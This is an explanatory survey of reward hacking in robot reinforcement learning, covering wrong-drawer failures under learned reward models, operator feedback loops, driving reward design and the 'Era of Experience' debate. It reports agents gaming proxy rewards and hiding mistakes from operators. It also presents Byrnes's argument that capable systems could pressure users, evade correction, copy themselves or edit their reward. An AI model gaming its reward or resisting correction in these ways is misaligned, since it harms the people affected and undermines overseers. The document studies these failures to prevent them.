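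In one case, neural networks controlled a car that had to merge onto a motorway. The aim was to reduce the average journey time, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slowed the traffic a little, while larger ones stopped it on the slip road. Suppose that 19 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting. If it merges, all 20 drive at 28 metres per second. If it never moves, the others drive at 30 and the average over all 20 is 28.5, so the reward is higher even though one car never arrives.

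Longer training, finer control and better sensors could also lower the true reward. But in one version of the video game, larger networks scored better on both the flawed reward and the true one. The flawed reward in that version favoured keeping a plane in the air while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks flew more skilfully. The study used small agents in simulators, so it shows that the effect exists but not how common it is in robots.

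In most of the pairs, the flawed and true rewards were strongly correlated. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on such correlations. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions of some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because higher speeds go with shorter journeys in ordinary traffic. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy does. An engineer who applied this test by tracking journey times would have caught the stopped car.

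### The wrong drawer

Task success can also rise while a harmful mistake becomes more common. Luo, Xu and colleagues showed this in *CRITICHACK* (2026) with a robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They counted a wrong-drawer failure when the arm did not open the middle drawer far enough and pulled the upper one out by more than 20 millimetres.

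The arm had first learned from demonstrations. The researchers then trained its policy in simulation for 5,040 attempts per run. In some runs, the only reward was the probability of task completion that Robometer estimated at the end of each attempt. In other runs, the reward came from RoboReward or from the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. The researchers judged all the trained policies by the drawers' positions in the simulator. The reward models did not have access to these positions.

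| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| Measured drawer opening | 31.1% | 15.7% |

Training with Robometer as the reward raised success by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Training with the measured drawer opening as the reward raised success by 13.9 points and changed wrong-drawer failures by 1.6 points, which was within the margin of error. The two groups of runs differed only in the reward, so the reward caused the difference in results.

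The researchers then ran the policies on a physical Franka arm and a matching cabinet, with 120 trials for the starting policy and 120 for each reward. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on the measured opening. The 14.2-point difference between the two rewards has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 points. This is good evidence that the effect persists on hardware, though it comes from one task and three training runs per reward. Most trials still failed under both rewards, although success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the measured opening.

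Whether this meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking depends on how much harm opening the wrong drawer does. If only success counts, the trained policy is better than the one it started from. If opening the wrong drawer does as much harm as opening the right one does good, the gain of 10.2 points is slightly smaller than the loss of 10.9, so training has made the robot worse. Counting only successes is reasonable for a drawer of socks but not for a drawer of medicines.

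### Why both checks passed

Engineers commonly check that a reward model can distinguish successes from failures, and that task success rises during training. Robometer passed both checks.

The usual measure for the first is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer achieved 0.850. But between successes and wrong-drawer failures alone, it achieved only 0.539. Of the 424 failed attempts, 72 opened the wrong drawer and 352 failed in other ways, mostly by making little progress, and Robometer separated those from successes with 0.914. The overall figure is a weighted average:

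(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

So five-sixths of the test consisted of easy cases.

Luo and colleagues also rescored the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, all the scores fell sharply, so Robometer responds to the kind of task. But when the instruction was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that had opened the top one, so the scores barely reflected which drawer the instruction meant.

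Success also rose, because most of the starting policy's failures scored very low and training replaced them with both successes and wrong-drawer attempts. In a further experiment with a different starting policy, the researchers compared the same starting conditions before and after training. Across five runs, 302 attempts that had failed in other ways became successes, and 189 became wrong-drawer failures.

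### The exponential rule

A standard model of this kind of training explains the pattern. It assumes that training maximises the average reward minus β times the distance from the starting policy, where distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best policy under this objective follows a simple rule:

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

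A smaller β lets the policy move further from where it started to increase the reward. The example in the table below uses invented scores and β = 0.3, and assumes that all attempts with the same outcome have the same score.

| Outcome | Before | Score | exp(score/0.3) | Before × exp | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.70 | 10.3 | 1.77 | 36% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.65 | 8.7 | 1.23 | 25% |
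| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.30 | 2.7 | 1.87 | 38% |

The last column divides each product by the total of the products, 4.87. The share of wrong-drawer failures nearly doubles even though they score lower than successes. At first, an outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average of all attempts, which is 0.42 here. Robometer's actual averages have the same pattern, with 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall.

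In this example, optimizing harder for the reward by lowering β eventually favours success, but slowly. Wrong-drawer failures peak at about 32% of outcomes at β = 0.12 and still make up 23% at β = 0.05, where almost all the rest are successes.

If the wrong outcome scores highest, optimizing the score harder makes the robot succeed less often. Luo and colleagues saw this in a more restricted experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to a frozen policy. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. The usual check on task success would catch this case.

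The rule is less exact for training that changes the whole policy, because such training can create new behaviours, while the rule only accounts for changes in how often existing ones occur. When the researchers fitted β to the increase in reward across all eight Robometer runs, the rule predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. The measured increases were 10.0 points for success and 10.2 for wrong-drawer failures.

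### Predicting the failure and repairing the reward

The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts and their scores, so engineers can use it as a warning before training. Luo and colleagues tested this on a second simulated task, in which the arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy cube. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it did so instead of stacking the right cube. The relevant comparison was therefore between the scores of those two outcomes.

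Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from one of the two positions. The researchers predicted that training would increase wrong stacks when a nearly red decoy was in that position, but not when the two cubes were swapped or when the decoy was blue, which Robometer could distinguish more easily. As predicted, wrong stacks increased only in the first arrangement, from 20% to 69%. They fell from 18% to zero in each of the other two.

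For this check, engineers run the starting policy once, label what happened in each attempt, and compare the reward model's average score for the wrong outcome with its average score for the attempts that outcome could replace. This took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. The prediction was right in all nine studies that trained the whole policy, and in seven of them the researchers had made it beforehand. On video of the physical arm's starting policy, the reward model gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all attempts together, so the check would have flagged the problem there too. Its main weakness is that someone has to think of the wrong outcome before they can label it.

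Their repair removes the credit for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, the program puts every object that the instruction does not name back where it started, renders the images again and has Robometer score the new images. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer then looks as if nothing had happened. On the stacking task, the robot stopped building wrong stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 percentage points, but the change in wrong-drawer failures was again within the margin of error. On the physical arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, close to the 10.0% for policies trained on the measured drawer opening.

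Giving no reward whenever another object moved was much worse. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the arm had also nudged another drawer by more than a millimetre, so those successes earned no reward. Training on this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

Re-rendering requires a simulator that can reset individual objects, although the trained policy can then work on a real robot arm. It covers only objects that the instruction doesn't mention, so it would not stop a robot from yanking the correct drawer off its rails.

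### Unsafe behaviour that looks like progress

Reward models can miss several things, including the wrong object. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models with human judgements from RoboArena, a benchmark in which people run policies on real robots and score each attempt from 0 to 100. The models were Robo-Dopamine; ReWiND, which learns from successful demonstrations and altered copies of them; and GVL, which prompts a general-purpose model, here GPT-5, to score video frames.

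When judging which of two attempts was better, the models agreed with people in 72–77% of cases for simple picking and placing. Agreement was mostly in the low to mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects, and 52–62% for using tools. Guessing would give 50%.

Some of the errors concerned safety. In one test, the researchers instructed their own robot to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high scores that kept rising during the collision. In another video, a robot pouring nuts from a cup spilled some outside the plate, and the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. In both cases, the models rewarded the robot for getting closer to the end of the task.

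Tian and colleagues blame the shortage of recorded failures in robot datasets. A camera cannot show force or touch, but they argue that people judge these attempts well without such signals. Limited sensing may still explain some failures, such as the care robot in BIRD pressing too hard on a patient's arm, but a lid hitting a bowl is visible on camera.

### How well the remedies work

**Staying near a trusted policy.** Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty from the proxy reward:

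proxy return − λ × √χ²

Here χ² (chi-squared) compares how often the new and trusted policies encounter each situation and take each action in it. For each pair of situation and action, it squares the difference between the two frequencies and divides the result by the trusted policy's frequency. The weight λ can be smaller if the proxy correlates more closely with the true reward. This objective provably gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Penalising only the difference in actions, as is common for language models, can overlook small changes in action that lead to very different situations.

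Dividing by the old frequency makes the penalty larger for unfamiliar behaviour. If a trusted driving policy stands still on the slip road 1% of the time and a new one does so 50% of the time, √χ² is about 4.9. The penalty is much smaller for a mistake that the trusted policy already makes. If wrong-drawer failures rise from 14% to 25%, with all other outcomes grouped together, √χ² is only 0.3.

Laidlaw and colleagues' method achieved a higher true reward than penalising differences in actions, both in simulations of traffic, an epidemic and insulin dosing and in training a language model. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) object in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the method still relies on one fixed proxy. They train the policy against the worst reward that has a given correlation with the proxy, and report better worst-case returns in five environments.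 With either method, the designer still has to judge how good the proxy is, choosing a value for the correlation without knowing the true reward. The correlation also doesn't measure how well the proxy matches the true reward in situations that the trusted policy never encounters.

The drawer experiments show the limits of caution more directly, although Luo and colleagues measured distance by the difference in actions. In the runs from the second starting policy, wrong-drawer failures had risen by 0.7 points and success by 1.1 points after a quarter of the training. By the end, failures had risen by 3.8 points and success by 8.4. Stopping early would have reduced both the harm and the benefit. The direction of the policy's change mattered more than its size. From the first starting policy, training on the measured opening moved the policy almost as far as training with Robometer did, without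 a comparable increase in wrong-drawer failures.

Another remedy is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and trust a high score only if they agree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) introduced this for language models. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes that paper's two cautious rules: using the lowest score, or deducting more when the scores vary more. Both work only if the models make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles did better than single models, especially if their members had separate pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Some kinds of reward hacking remained because every member made similar errors.

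Robot reward models may well have the same problem. RoboReward gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score, 0.95, and Robometer gave successes 0.64 and the failures 0.61. Using the lower of the two models' scores would probably not have protected the drawer policy, though Luo and colleagues did not test this.

Tian and colleagues added examples of failure to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of failures made little difference. Videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks but did not help with tool use. Adding scores for each moment of a failed attempt raised accuracy by about 10%, even on pouring and tool use, though many errors remained. The model produced these scores itself, and the researchers kept the ones that matched people's preferences.

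Luo and colleagues got a larger gain from a small classifier trained on 384 attempts at the drawer task, labelled by the simulator. With its output as the reward for the second starting policy, success rose by 15.8 points, compared with 8.4 for Robometer, and wrong-drawer failures did not increase. But the classifier works only for that task, and some of its examples came from policies that had already trained against a learned reward. For general reward models, Luo and colleagues recommend training examples that show the same action on a different object in the scene. These failures are much harder to recognise than RoboReward's artificial ones, such as the pepper video paired with an instruction to clean the pot.

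Tian and colleagues also consider formal rules, such as "the lid must never touch the bowl", as an alternative to learned rewards. Engineers can inspect such rules and need little data for them, but writing enough of them for an ordinary kitchen is hard. The researchers suggest using both rules and learned rewards.

**Separate task metrics.** Luo and colleagues discovered the problem and confirmed the repair by measuring outcomes independently of the reward, although such measurement does not itself repair anything. A single success rate is not enough, because theirs rose throughout. They separately counted wrong-drawer failures and all attempts that opened the upper drawer, since an arm can open both drawers and still succeed. Neither count would reveal unnatural movement, which some simulated robots in BIRD showed while completing the task.

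The sudden shifts Pan and colleagues found are a reason to repeat these measurements whenever the policy changes, since the earlier trend may give no warning. Repeating them in a simulator takes almost no effort once the program can recognise each outcome, but on hardware someone has to watch the videos.

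## Robots that keep learning at work, and whose feedback trains them

A robot that keeps learning at work often gets its rewards from operators or customers. They help set its objective through this feedback, sometimes without meaning to.

### A few hours of practice with an operator

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe HIL-SERL, a system from the University of California, Berkeley that trains robot arms on real hardware. To teach an arm to push a memory card into a computer's motherboard, they work as follows:

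1. An operator steers the arm for about five minutes to record roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier learns to tell them apart from camera images.
2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The arm attempts the task and receives a reward only when the classifier recognises success.
4. If the arm gets stuck or heads for trouble, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse and then lets go again.
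5. The training program updates the policy as the attempts continue. Half of its examples come from the demonstrations and corrections, and half from everything recorded during practice.
6. A script or the operator puts the card back for the next attempt.

The researchers trained robot arms on 12 tasks, which included fitting a car dashboard and flipping an object in a pan. Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours to learn, and the longest took six. The resulting policies succeeded in all 100 test trials of every task. Policies that only imitated people succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average, although for most tasks they had trained on the same number of attempts and corrections. They were also slower, taking 9.6 seconds per task compared with 5.4.

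The arms still depended heavily on people. On three of the tasks, the researchers gave the arms 200 demonstrations but no corrections. Success fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard, but stayed at 100% for the pan. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the arms never succeeded at any of the three.

### π∗0.6 and practice in batches

The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses a slower version of this loop for longer jobs. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, present a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. They improve it with a method called RECAP. The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots, and then from demonstrations of the job in question. After that, a two-armed robot attempts the job hundreds of times, and an operator takes over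 in some of the attempts. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, which determines the reward:

- −1 for every step before the last;
- 0 at the last step if the attempt succeeded;
- −C at the last step if it failed, where C is a large number.

A second network, the value function, learns to predict the return from each moment, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. The program then works out the advantage of an action, meaning how much better things went than predicted:

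advantage = rewards over the next few steps + new prediction − old prediction

Suppose the value function predicts that a robot folding a shirt needs another 3,000 steps. If 50 steps later it predicts 2,900, the advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = 50, because the robot has done 100 steps' worth of work in 50. If instead the robot has dropped a sleeve and the prediction rises to 3,200, the advantage is −250.

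The program labels an action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and negative otherwise. The policy trains on all the actions and their labels. When the robot is at work, the policy always receives the label "positive", so it produces the kind of action that earlier led to faster progress. This method also learns from bad attempts, which imitation would have to leave out.

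The company collects a batch of attempts, retrains the model and puts it back on the robot. The policy is frozen between updates, so testers can examine each version before the robot uses it at work.

According to the company's own figures, practice on the robot more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success exceeded 90% on every job except the varied laundry, which the researchers measured on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight. For folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without any corrections raised successes per hour by 50%. Assembling cardboard boxes took two rounds of 960 attempts, 360 of them with an operator ready to step in. Boxes per hour fell after the first round, which shows that a single update can make a working robot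 worse, but had doubled by the end of the second.

In February 2026 Physical Intelligence published results from a partner, Weave, whose robots fold laundry. According to these company figures, adding Weave's data to the model's first stage of training halved the number of interventions per load and reduced repeated missed grasps by 42%. The models in this comparison learned by imitation, so the result shows the value of a partner's data rather than of rewards.

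Academic groups have continued to build on HIL-SERL. *ReF-HIL* (2026) shapes the value estimates around the actions that people chose, and compares this method with HIL-SERL on five real tasks, some with soft objects. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) argues that such systems have to learn a whole task by trial and error instead of separating it into stages, and that they do not explicitly handle changes in the camera images.

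### What each signal rewards

**A success button** rewards the robot for ending in a state that a particular person accepts. Changing what counts as success can quickly change the robot's behaviour. In one experiment, researchers at Physical Intelligence laid out a T-shirt in a way that often made the robot misfold it, and counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts with no corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

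A button with two settings also records all failures the same way. In the espresso task, spilling the coffee and taking longer than 200 seconds both counted as failures, and RECAP's reward gives both the same penalty, C. Once a robot can no longer finish in time, the reward does not favor a late coffee over a spilled one.

Robots can learn from **an operator's takeover** in several ways. RECAP labels all the operator's actions as positive, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always give good corrections, but add that even experts are inconsistent and that corrections do little to make the robot faster. HIL-SERL instead estimates the value of the corrections from the rewards that follow, so the arm can learn to outperform its operator.

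Long takeovers can distort that estimate. If an operator regularly rescues the arm from a bad position and finishes the task, the records contain bad positions followed by success, and the program may overrate those positions. Luo and colleagues therefore advise operators against repeatedly finishing the task for the arm, especially early in training.

A company could also subtract points for every takeover, since operators' time is expensive. Neither system does this, though HIL-SERL's developers use a falling takeover rate as evidence that a policy is improving. With this penalty, a robot would score higher by avoiding takeovers, whether it did so by working well or by making its mistakes where the operator does not notice them.

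HIL-SERL's objective accounts for time by discounting later rewards. At a discount of 0.99 and ten commands a second, a reward of 1 for success is worth 0.58 if it comes after 5.4 seconds and 0.38 if it comes after 9.6. RECAP has no discount and instead subtracts 1 for each step and C for a failure. If C were 30,000, finishing every attempt one second, or 50 steps, sooner would offset one extra failure in 600 attempts. If C were too small, a slow robot could get a higher return by failing early than by completing the task.

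A heavy penalty for failure has side effects. Morgenstein, a robotics researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, describes humanoids that take many small, unsteady steps, and suggests that this gait makes sense in a simulation where falling carries the largest penalty.

A customer's rating arrives after the job and covers thousands of motor commands, so the training program has to determine which commands led to it. The rating also reflects only what the customer noticed. HIL-SERL and RECAP instead rely on operators and trained raters, who can at least watch the whole attempt.

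### Bystanders who give no feedback

Suppose a hotel robot is carrying an order to a room when it finds a guest standing in the corridor. It can wait for the guest to move, in which case the trip takes 80 seconds, or squeeze past in 60. The hotel has chosen this reward for each trip:

r = 10 for delivery − 0.1 per second − 5 if an operator takes over

Operators take over on 10% of trips when the robot waits, because it looks stuck, but on only 1% when it squeezes past. The robot's average reward is then 10 − 8 − 0.5 = 1.5 for waiting and 10 − 6 − 0.05 = 3.95 for squeezing past. The table shows what happens if the hotel changes the arrangement.

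| Arrangement | Waiting | Squeezing past |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 1.5 | 3.95 |
| No charge for time | 9.5 | 9.95 |
| Operators stop 60% of close passes | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| The same, but operators watch only one trip in five | 1.9 | 3.4 |

The reward does not account for the guest in the corridor, who may be frightened or have to press against the wall. Removing the time penalty is not enough to fix this, because the penalty for operator takeovers also favours squeezing past. The robot learns to wait only if operators intervene on the guest's behalf, which requires them to watch most trips. Adding the customer's rating to the reward would make the problem worse, because the customer gets the order 20 seconds sooner when the robot squeezes past and never sees what happens in the corridor.

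The hotel could instead set a minimum distance from people as a constraint, which the robot would enforce using its sensors. That protects guests who never give feedback, although someone still has to choose the distance for them.

### Accidents and resets

Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* that when a robot learns by trial and error, every failure may damage the robot, the objects it handles or its surroundings. HIL-SERL limits this danger with a low-level controller that keeps contact gentle even when the policy tries random actions, and with an operator who can take over. RECAP explores less, relying mostly on small random variations in a policy that already works fairly well. This is safer but makes the robot less likely to discover a very different way of doing the job.

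Both systems used arms on a fixed base to practise fairly contained jobs. A robot that walks or drives among people can do more harm while it experiments, and an operator has less time to stop it.

After each attempt, someone also has to reset the task by unfolding the shirt or flattening the box. With a ten-minute limit per attempt, one round of 960 box attempts could take 160 hours of robot time, and people would also have to label the results. In a University of Southern California blog post, Zhang and Anwar argue that human labels, demonstrations and resets cannot keep up with the variety of real workplaces. Their reward model, ReWiND, can replace the human judge, and they report that it helped a robot's policies improve fivefold in an hour of practice. It does not remove the need for resets, which they call the "elephant in the room". Robots may be able to do some resets themselves by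 learning tasks that undo each other, such as opening and closing a drawer, but they cannot put a broken glass back together. They will therefore tend to get more practice with mistakes that are easy to undo, and little with the ones that matter most.

### Many users and many updates

A robot that serves one household can learn that household's habits, but if a company trains a single policy for all its customers, someone has to decide whose feedback counts. Suppose 60 households want toys put away in a box and 40 want a child's half-built tower left alone. If every household sends one rating a week, the ratings favor the box by 60 to 40. If the 40 are annoyed enough to send three ratings each, the ratings favor leaving the tower by 120 to 60, though the company may never have decided to give annoyed customers more weight.

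A policy that takes the household as an input could satisfy both groups, but this wouldn't help when two people in the same home disagree. Operators also disagree. If one operator always straightens the sleeves first and another starts with the collar, RECAP labels both as positive, and the policy learns a mixture of the two.

Small changes can also add up over many updates. In a hypothetical fleet, faster trips earn more reward, and each update reduces the distance the robots keep from people they pass by 2%. The company tests every new version against the previous one and allows this distance to change by up to 3%. Every update passes, but after 20 of them a distance of 1 metre has shrunk to 67 centimetres. If the company had compared each version with the original, the second update would have failed.

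RECAP starts each round of training from the original pretrained model instead of the latest one, which Amin and colleagues found useful for avoiding drift. This should also reduce the problem Brown and Young found in their maze agents, which kept some preferences from earlier training. But the safeguard is partial, because the recorded attempts and their labels carry over from round to round. If raters gradually become more tolerant of close passes, a restarted model will still learn their new standard. The published experiments with repeated rounds cover only two rounds on a few robots, so they give little evidence about drift over hundreds of updates.

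A mistake in the feedback can spread further in a larger fleet. Weave's data improved a model that Physical Intelligence trains for many uses, and recordings from a carelessly run workplace could enter such a model in the same way. Regulators have difficulty deciding how much a product can change after sale before it counts as a new one, and militaries face the same difficulty when deciding when a weapon that learns must be retested.

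### The "Era of Experience" debate

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI systems in general should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. If an expert grades an action in advance, a system cannot discover strategies that the expert underrates. They therefore want grounded rewards, which measure the results of an action. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward could come from someone who has eaten the cake, but not from an expert who has only read the recipe.

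HIL-SERL is evidence for part of this argument, because its arms became faster and more reliable than policies that imitated people. But the arms that started with no human help learned nothing, so the results from robots support combining experience with human guidance.

Silver and Sutton propose letting users choose the goal by making the reward function a neural network. For the goal "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would then adjust the network, so a robot could learn a lot from only a little human feedback.

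Silver and Sutton see safety benefits in systems that keep learning. Such systems can adapt when a part breaks or people are upset, changes that a frozen system can fail to detect. Users could also gradually correct a bad reward before it did great harm. They concede that systems which pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to intervene, and that their proposal does not guarantee perfect alignment. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post from August 2026, objects that Silver and Sutton do not explain which signal should take priority when two conflict.

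The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) raises a more basic objection in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. A capable system could increase the fitness reward by forcing the user to exercise, or by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, the system could pressure the user into giving good ratings. Byrnes argues that using feedback to choose among many reward functions does not help if all of them would lead to dangerous behaviour.

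Byrnes accepts that developers can now fix such problems by switching a system off, changing the reward and trying again. He argues that this stops working once a system can foresee the correction and plan around it. Goal misgeneralisation adds to the danger, because a system chooses plans using its learned estimate of their value, and the actual reward corrects that estimate only after the system has carried out the plan. The correction comes too late if the system has already copied itself elsewhere or edited its own reward.

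Silver had addressed part of this in a podcast that Byrnes quotes. He said a system told to make paperclips would change course once it began to distress people, though he did not claim to have the full answer. Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025. In a later talk reported by BetaKit, Sutton opposed regulating AI out of fear and called for "decentralized cooperation" between people or machines with different goals. His proposal concerns how society should treat AI and does not include a reward that would prevent the behaviour Byrnes describes.

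Byrnes is writing about systems much more capable than a laundry robot, and the need for a new kind of reward depends on whether such systems will learn mainly by reinforcement, as he, Silver and Sutton all expect. Training with Robometer made a robot arm open the wrong drawer more often, which gives some support to his claim that a learned reward changes the form of reward hacking without removing it. Silver and Sutton's remedy, correction through feedback, requires that the people harmed be among those whose feedback counts. In the hotel, for example, the customer and the operator can both be satisfied while the robot keeps squeezing past guests.

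## Cars, care and surgery: objectives where mistakes injure people

The hotel robot that squeezes past guests may frighten or bruise someone, but a car that trades other people's safety for speed in the same way can kill. The car's reward implies an acceptable number of crashes, even if nobody has calculated it.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) collected 19 papers on training cars by reinforcement learning and examined ten of the reward functions closely. For nine of these, they could compare three trips, in which the car reaches its destination, crashes halfway there, or never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would rank the successful trip first and the crash last.

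Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return than staying parked, although one of the seven was for a racing game. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator that many researchers use, gives 1 point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 for a total wreck. Knox and colleagues estimate that a car that drives 500 metres and then crashes earns 501 points, while a parked car earns 0.

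### The crash rate implied by a reward

The other two rewards ranked the trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues worked out how often the car could crash before staying parked would score better. They looked for the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

One of the two rewards comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections. It deducts 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues left out the discount and assumed a time limit of 20 seconds and a crossing of about 20 metres that takes 4 seconds.

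| Trip | Time penalty | Result | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Stays put until time runs out | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Crashes halfway | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |

Solving for p gives

p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

or about 5.06 safe crossings per crash. The crash itself adds half a crossing, so the car covers 5.56 × 20 metres, or about 111 metres, per collision. Under this reward, a car that crashed every 120 metres would do better to drive than to stay where it is.

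The other reward, designed for driving through crowds, has a break-even point of about 1 kilometre per collision, the strictest of the nine. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17.

The break-even point does not predict how often a trained car will crash, because a policy still loses 10 points in a collision and so learns to avoid collisions when it can do so without losing much time. The comparison with human drivers is also rough, because 20 metres of intersection are more dangerous than 20 metres of average road, but that difference explains little of a 2,000-fold gap.

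Raising the penalty would correct the ranking. Allowing one crash per 2,000 kilometres means allowing one per about 100,000 crossings. Each safe crossing is worth 1.8 more than staying put, so the penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10. An untrained car would then probably learn to stay parked, like the delivery robot with the large penalty for bumps. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or training with a small penalty and gradually raising it to the true one.

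At least 13 of the 19 papers also used shaping, such as a penalty for changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving over when a pedestrian behaves unpredictably. Only one of the ten papers examined closely fully described its reward, discount, time step and conditions for ending an attempt. Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details from the other papers' authors.

### Who decides what a minute is worth

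The survey covers research up to 2020, and driving companies have since published different approaches. One is to train a model on human driving first, then use rewards to correct its behavior. *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a 2022 Waymo paper, reported that copying people worked well in easy traffic. Adding a simple reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road reduced failures in the hardest situations by more than 38%. Nvidia took a similar approach in 2025 with Alpamayo-R1, a model that generates text explaining its driving decisions. Nvidia first trained it on recordings, then used rewards for sound explanations, movements that match them, and paths that stay close to a human driver's and avoid collisions and jerky motion.

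Apple researchers used no recordings of human driving in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, also from 2025. Their simulated cars drove 1.6 billion kilometres among copies of themselves. The researchers varied the reward weights from car to car and gave each car's weights to the policy as an input, so the same network can drive cautiously or aggressively depending on the weights someone enters.

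These are research publications, and companies seldom publish the weights used in the software on the road. In practice, a company's engineers and managers choose the balance between progress, comfort and risk. Pedestrians and cyclists, unlike passengers, can't switch to another service if they dislike that balance.

Even progress is hard to define. Suppose one taxi service always drops passengers off halfway, and another cancels half its trips but completes the rest. A reward for the share of the route completed gives both the same average score, though Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

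One proposal is to express every effect of a trip in money and add up the effects on everyone. Governments already have a figure for deaths. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, based on small reductions in the risk of death. If a faster route adds a one-in-100-million risk of killing someone, that risk costs 11.6 cents. A car with this objective would take the route if the time saved were worth more than that.

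Giving each effect a numerical value makes the trade-off between travel time and safety visible, so people can argue about it. It does not settle who should bear the risk when the passenger saves time but a cyclist may face the danger. Some effects also have no obvious numerical value, such as a passenger's fear when the car brakes safely but late.

### Force, pain and dignity

Care and surgical robots can do harm that doesn't appear in the data used to compute the reward, whereas a car's sensors can at least register a collision. For example, a reward for helping someone into a jacket might measure how far the sleeve has moved up the arm, and it would rise just as fast if the robot twisted the person's stiff shoulder.

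Engineers can add a force sensor, but one in the robot's wrist measures the total push, not the pressure where a seam digs in. A push that is harmless to one person can tear another's fragile skin. The force term in the reward also needs a large enough weight, and its weight was too small for the simulated care robot that pressed with more than 3 kilonewtons.

Robots have no sensor for pain. They can watch for flinching or rely on the patient to complain, but some people who need the most help cannot move or speak. A reward based on complaints would score their silence the same as comfort. Dignity is even harder to measure. If a robot leaves someone half-dressed beside an open door while it plans its next movement, an ordinary reward includes only a small penalty for the few seconds lost.

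Tests on people are still small. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University trained a dressing policy by reinforcement learning in simulation for their 2023 study, *One Policy to Dress Them All*, then tried it on 17 people in 510 trials. On average, the sleeve covered 86% of the arm's length. This measures how far the dressing progressed, but only the wearers could judge whether it was comfortable.

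In surgery, one of the most advanced demonstrations of autonomy used imitation instead of reward. Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported in 2025 that their system, SRT-H, had completed the clipping and cutting steps of gallbladder removal on all eight organs they tested. The organs had been removed from pigs, so the test could not show how the robot would cope with bleeding or breathing, or what its mistakes would do to a patient. A robot that copies surgeons who handle tissue gently may also be gentle, but its training score does not measure tissue damage.

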